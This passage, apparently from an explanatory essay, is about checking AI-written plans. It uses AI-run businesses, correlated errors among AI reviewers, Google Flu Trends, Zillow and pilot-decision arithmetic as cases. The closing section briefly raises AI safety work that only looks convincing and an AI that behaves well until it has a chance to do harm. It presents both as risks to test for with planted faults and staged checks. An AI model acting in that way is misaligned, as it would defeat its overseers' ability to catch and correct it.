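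Luna also wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. One of the company's founders thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

The second business is a café in Stockholm, where baristas take instructions from Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, hired the staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables, but it was worse at ordering supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post saying that Mona bought 120 eggs in the first week for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

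Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, also reports orders for 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. By 12 May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though part of that was the cost of opening. Andon Labs blamed the strange orders on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, saying that Mona lost track of old orders when they dropped out of that text.

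Six months later the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the fees for running the AI model equaled or exceeded the day's revenue on many days.

### Three kinds of failure

These businesses failed for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Ordering the eggs was a planning error, because the agent did not check its plan against the kitchen's equipment. A list of the equipment or a question to a barista would have prevented the order. Storing the rules and past orders where the agent has to read them before it acts could similarly prevent the forgotten policy and the repeated orders. Newer models may also make fewer such mistakes.

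A plan may be reasonable until customers try to manipulate the agent. The simulated buyers in Vending-Bench respond to price and weather, and some demand refunds, but this doesn't resemble an office where dozens of people compete to get a metal cube for free. Andon Labs can add such customers to the simulation, as it did with dishonest suppliers, but only after encountering them in the real world. Anthropic gives the variety of unexpected situations as one reason for running the shop.

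A weak business idea might fail under a human manager too. Suppose a café's average customer pays $12, of which $4 goes on ingredients. Nine customers a day would leave $72 after ingredients, while one barista working eight hours at $25 an hour costs $200. The café would need 25 customers a day to pay that barista, before any rent. Perfect ordering could not close the gap, because nine customers would bring in only $108 even if the ingredients were free. If the real café's figures are at all similar, the eggs and gloves explain little of its continuing loss.

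According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a company post, Andon Labs points to high rent and wages at both the shop and the café. It expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve. The agents could still be partly to blame for the lack of customers, since Luna chose the candles and the prices. One of the founders suggested that Luna could do each task separately but might lack some strategic ability. To tell whether the manager or the location is at fault, Andon Labs would need to give a human manager a similar shop with the same lease and budget.

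A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had no lease or staff and left the choice of business entirely to the models. Three models each started five real online businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website. The agents had to work without help and could not send unsolicited sales messages. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

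| Model | Sales from five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money. The model with the smallest loss sold nothing and spent little on advertising, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Ranking by profit over 77 hours therefore rewards caution more than good ideas. Many new businesses run by people would also show a loss after three days. Claude Fable 5.2's eleven sales may be the more promising sign, but a longer trial would be needed to show whether its sales could ever cover the cost of finding customers.

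### A plan that worked, and the cases people hear about

One success with a measured result comes from Google's data centres. Each computer there has a fixed number of processor cores and a fixed amount of memory, and a scheduler assigns each job to a computer. Suppose a computer has 16 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, and each job needs two cores and 16 gigabytes. Four jobs use all the memory but only eight cores, leaving the other eight idle. A better scheduler would mix these jobs with others that need many cores and little memory.

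*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes an AI system that wrote a new rule for this decision. Language models proposed many versions of the rule, and a simulator based on records of Google's own jobs scored each one. The best version also did well on more recent jobs that were not used to develop it, so Google deployed it across its data centres. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise stand idle.

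The problem suited an AI-written plan much better than running a café does. The simulator used records from the same system that would run the rule, and engineers could measure the result directly. Computing jobs also don't haggle or lose interest in a product, as customers do. The rule was short enough for engineers to read. These conditions don't guarantee success elsewhere, but it may help to look for them before expecting a simulated gain to appear in practice.

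Google had good reason to publish this result, but a company that tried an AI-written schedule and saved nothing would have little reason to write about it. Published successes are therefore weak evidence of how often such plans succeed. News reports have the opposite bias when failures are funny, since a café would not have made the news for ordering the right number of eggs.

The timing of an evaluation also matters. On 12 May 2026, Landymore's headline described Gemini as "inexorably" driving the Stockholm café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both articles covered the café's first weeks. Early sales were roughly $200 a day, probably more than on a typical day in November, when the café had fewer than ten purchases. Many of the early customers may have come out of curiosity about the first AI-run café. An evaluation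 based on the first month would therefore have measured the effect of publicity as well as the business itself.

The best protection is to decide in advance which plans to count and when to count them, then report every one. Andon Labs did this with its fifteen online businesses. Si and colleagues registered their design before they began and reported all 43 finished projects. Their paper also reports that 23 of the 66 people who started the study did not finish. Only one of the 23 stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out. The others gave personal reasons, so the missing projects probably did not change the result much.

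## Deciding whether to act and watching the results

After the checks, somebody has to decide whether to carry out the plan, try it on a small scale or reject it. Suppose an AI system proposes that the clinic open in the evenings. If the system's model of demand is right, the clinic gains $100,000. If the model is wrong, the clinic loses $200,000 on staff and equipment it does not need. After the checks, the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is right. The average value of acting at once is then

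0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $200,000 = $10,000

Rejecting the plan is worth nothing, so acting looks slightly better. But the clinic could also run a pilot, opening on a few evenings for a month at a cost of $5,000. Suppose the pilot would lead the manager to stop 80% of bad plans and, wrongly, 10% of good ones. The chance of going ahead with a good plan is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and the chance of going ahead with a bad one is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The average value is now

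0.63 × $100,000 − 0.06 × $200,000 − $5,000 = $46,000

The pilot would be better than acting at once if it cost less than $41,000. The manager can estimate the 80% and the 10% by simulating the month many times, first with the AI's model and then with a rival model in which few people come in the evening, and counting how often each would lead to a stop.

### When a pilot is not worth it

The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be right.

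| Chance that the model is right | Act at once | Pilot first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$140,000 | −$19,000 | Reject |
| 50% | −$50,000 | $20,000 | Pilot |
| 70% | $10,000 | $46,000 | Pilot |
| 95% | $85,000 | $78,500 | Act |

Running the pilot is the best choice if the manager's estimate is anywhere between about 35% and 91%, so the estimate does not need to be precise. At 95%, acting would be the better choice even after a bad pilot. Because the result could not change the decision, even a free pilot would have no value.

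Delay or the wrong conditions can also make a pilot a poor choice. If a competitor will open in the meantime and cut the possible gain to $40,000, the pilot is worth only $8,200. If the pilot runs in a month with unusually few patients, it might stop only 10% of bad plans, no more than the share of good plans it stops, and its value would fall to $4,000.

An average doesn't show whether one of the possible losses would be ruinous. If losing $200,000 would close the clinic, the manager might sensibly decide against acting immediately, even though the average is positive. The pilot cuts the chance of that loss from 30% to 6%, which may matter more than the extra $36,000.

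### Why a second AI may not be independent

Before signing off a plan, the manager should ask for an independent review. The reviewer should not have written the plan or gain from its approval, and should have some information that did not come from the author. If the manager wrongly wrote in the note that consultations take ten minutes, two reviewers who work from the note will both miss the error, but somebody who times a morning's consultations could find it.

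Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they have the same blind spots, both miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

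p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With 20% each, this comes to 4% plus 16% times ρ.

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Knowing who made two models was not a reliable way to tell whether they would share errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

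*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

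9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had been independent. Kohli's equivalent number for human annotators on the same kind of question was 5.8, so adding a person to the review may help more than adding a third model. However, the sentences were often ambiguous, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people.

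Results also vary with the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. Confidence is little help in spotting a shared error. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared a wrong answer, they were usually consistent in giving it.

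Choosing a reviewer from another company seems to help less than choosing a better one. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using programs that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of program. The share of false claims that both accepted fell by about one percentage point with that type and rose by half a point with another. In the example with two reviewers who each miss 20%, the same drop in correlation would cut the shared misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a reviewer who misses 10% would cut the shared misses to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation.

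Most of these tests used questions with fixed answers. A reviewer of a plan has to think of the objections, so the rates could be quite different. The manager can measure them by planting known faults in copies of old plans. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, and 12 of those misses are shared, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. This test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

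Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no known answers. The manager asks each reviewer separately whether one doctor is enough and whether one doctor is too few. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they share an error. But two reviewers who consistently give the same wrong answer will pass the check.

### The sign-off record

Before the plan starts, whoever approves it should write down the basis for the approval. One page is enough. For the clinic's ordinary morning rota, the page might read as follows.

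| Entry | Clinic's record |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Weekly rota for weekday mornings in ordinary weeks, April to June |
| Checks done | A colleague reran the program from the original data, compared the model with the request, and compared its waits with records from 40 mornings |
| Assumptions not tested | Shorter waits do not attract more patients; every doctor takes the same time over notes |
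| Validation domain | Four to five arrivals an hour |
| Observation that stops the plan | The average weekly wait differs from the prediction by more than ten minutes, in the same direction, two weeks running |
| Action and person responsible | The practice nurse restores the old rota the same day |

The untested assumptions are the most useful entry for the person watching the results, because they help that person choose what to measure. Here the clinic should track the number of new patients as well as waits. A credibility grade could go on the same page, but it would not help the nurse decide when to stop.

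A stopping rule has to allow for chance. If the weekly error typically varies by about five minutes and follows a bell curve, it will exceed ten minutes in about 5% of weeks even when nothing is wrong, which means two or three false alarms a year. Requiring errors this large in the same direction two weeks in a row reduces this to about one false alarm in 19 years, if the weeks are independent. It also delays noticing a real fault by a week. A rule meant to catch a danger to patients should therefore trigger sooner, even if that causes more false alarms.

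### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many people in the US were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published figures from doctors' reports about two weeks later, so field data was always available to compare with the estimates.

Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 past data points. With so many terms, some will match by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which rise in winter as flu does. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google then built a new version in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic.

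The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting from 21 August 2011. It overestimated flu by more than 50% at times in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 the journal Nature reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than alarming news coverage, which may have prompted healthy people to search but cannot easily explain two years of errors. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Nobody outside Google could confirm this, because the company never published the search terms it used.

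Counting the high and low estimates would have given Google a good warning. At least 22 of the first 30 estimates were too high, even if all eight weeks without an overestimate fell in that period. A model equally likely to be high or low each week would have less than a 1% chance of producing that many overestimates. The true chance is somewhat higher, because one week's error tends to carry over to the next, but the pattern was strong enough to justify an investigation. Even with the CDC's reporting delay, Google could have seen it by early April 2012, ten months before the Nature report.

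Another sign was that a much simpler forecast, based on the CDC's older figures and the time of year, did better. Its average error was 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends on the same scale. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google announced a redesign after the 2012–13 season, which included a correction for unusual media attention. A clinic that uses an AI-written forecast can keep comparing it with a simple one, such as last week's average wait. It should also recheck the forecast whenever a supplier changes the booking software or the AI model behind the forecast.

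### Zillow's home-buying programme

The property website Zillow bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. It first tested the plan with small pilots in Phoenix and Las Vegas in 2018 (Lambert, 2022, *Zillow’s $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*). But a pilot is evidence only about the conditions it runs in, and the market in 2021 was very different.

The business depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. Zillow's public target was to keep the average return on the houses it sold within 2% of breaking even. Prices rose faster than expected, and on 4 May 2021 Zillow (2021) reported a return of 5.5% for the first quarter. On 5 August it reported 5.8% for the second. In Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), executives acknowledged that both results were outside the target range and said they expected the return to move back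 as price growth slowed. They had also made the company's offers more generous, and quarterly purchases had doubled to 3,805 houses.

Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's accounts show that the value of its unsold houses rose from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion in the nine months to the end of September. By then the market had cooled. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures showing that annual growth in sales of houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48% in May to about 3%. Lambert describes a house near Cincinnati that Zillow bought for $350,000, listed for $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000.

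On 2 November, Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on a call that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions by much more than the company had modelled as possible. The division lost $881 million before tax in 2021 (Zillow, 2022). The forecast Zillow made at the closure was also wrong, as write-downs over the final two quarters were $160 million smaller than expected.

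The owners' choices about which offers to accept may have made the errors more expensive. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. The average error is zero, but if owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so the houses it bought were not a random sample. The published figures do not show how much this selection added to the cost of the errors.

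The measurable warning sign came on 4 May 2021 with the return of 5.5%, six months before the closure and before Zillow bought most of the 13,485 houses it acquired in the second and third quarters. The return was easy to overlook as a warning because it was a profit, but it meant that the forecasts were off by more than the plan allowed. That was a reason to stop expanding until somebody had found out why, even though it did not show that the next error would be a loss. Zillow had a limit and measured the right quantity, but it kept buying after passing the limit twice.

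### Plans that nobody can try first

Some plans are unique, take decades to show results, or cannot be undone. Suppose the clinic plans to move across town and sell its old building. It cannot try the move on a small scale first, but it has several substitutes for a pilot.

| Substitute | What the clinic could do | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Testing parts | Rehearse a morning in the new rooms; test the new booking system | That the parts work together with real patients |
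| Past cases | Look up ten clinics that made a similar move | That this clinic resembles them |
| Worst-case bounds | Calculate the loss if half the patients do not follow | That no more than half will leave |
| Staged commitment | Rent the new building for a year before selling the old one | That no fault appears only later or at full size |

Testing the parts of a plan separately can give too much confidence in the whole. If a plan depends on five parts that each have a 95% chance of working, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five work is only 77%. The parts may also fail to fit together, as the two programs for the Mars Climate Orbiter did.

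A good record of past cases leaves more doubt than people might expect. If ten similar clinics moved and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten moves in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. Failed moves may also be missing from the record if the clinics closed and nobody wrote about them.

A worst-case bound can settle a decision without a forecast. If the clinic could survive losing half its patients, the manager does not need to know whether 10% or 30% will leave.

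Staged commitment is the closest substitute for a pilot. The evening plan has a 70% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 30% chance of losing $200,000. If the clinic can commit a quarter of the money first, and that stage always reveals a bad plan, the possible loss falls to $50,000 and the average value rises from $10,000 to $55,000. Staging does not help if the fault appears only at full size. London's Millennium Bridge, for example, would have passed a trial with 50 people because it swayed badly only under larger crowds. For a slow plan, such as a nuclear waste store, the first stage may have to last for decades before it reveals anything, and the operators need to be able to remove the waste.

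### AI-written plans for AI safety

Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making more capable AI systems safe. A plan for this might pass every test on today's systems and fail only after a company has deployed a more capable one, when it may be too late to correct the plan.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in a January 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong that deliberate sabotage by early AI systems is a smaller danger than safety work that looks convincing but does not solve the problem. If neither the AI nor the people checking it notice the mistake, a company could rely on the work when it builds a much more powerful system.

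One reply is that people can judge research they could not have produced. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluation is generally easier than generation, so people could supervise AI systems that do safety research. The trial of AI-written research ideas only partly supports this. Expert reviewers found faults once they had experimental results, but their scores for the proposals poorly predicted which would succeed.

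In an April 2025 essay on automating this research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work, such as arguments about how a future system would behave. He agrees that conceptual work is harder to evaluate. But he expects AI systems to help with experiments first, and thinks the results could give people better ways to check and trust the conceptual work. This order is reasonable, but it requires enough time between the experiments and the deployment of much stronger systems.

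Using another AI as the reviewer raises the problem of shared errors again. Researchers can measure these errors by planting known faults in safety plans, and they can repeat the test with each new generation of models.

Companies could also increase the capability of their systems in small steps and check the safety plan's predictions at each one. This would catch a failure that grows gradually, but it might miss a system that behaves well at every stage because it has never had the chance to do serious harm. The sign-off record should therefore include the most capable system the plan has been tested on. It should also include an observation that would stop the next step before deployment, such as reviewers missing more than an agreed share of the planted faults.
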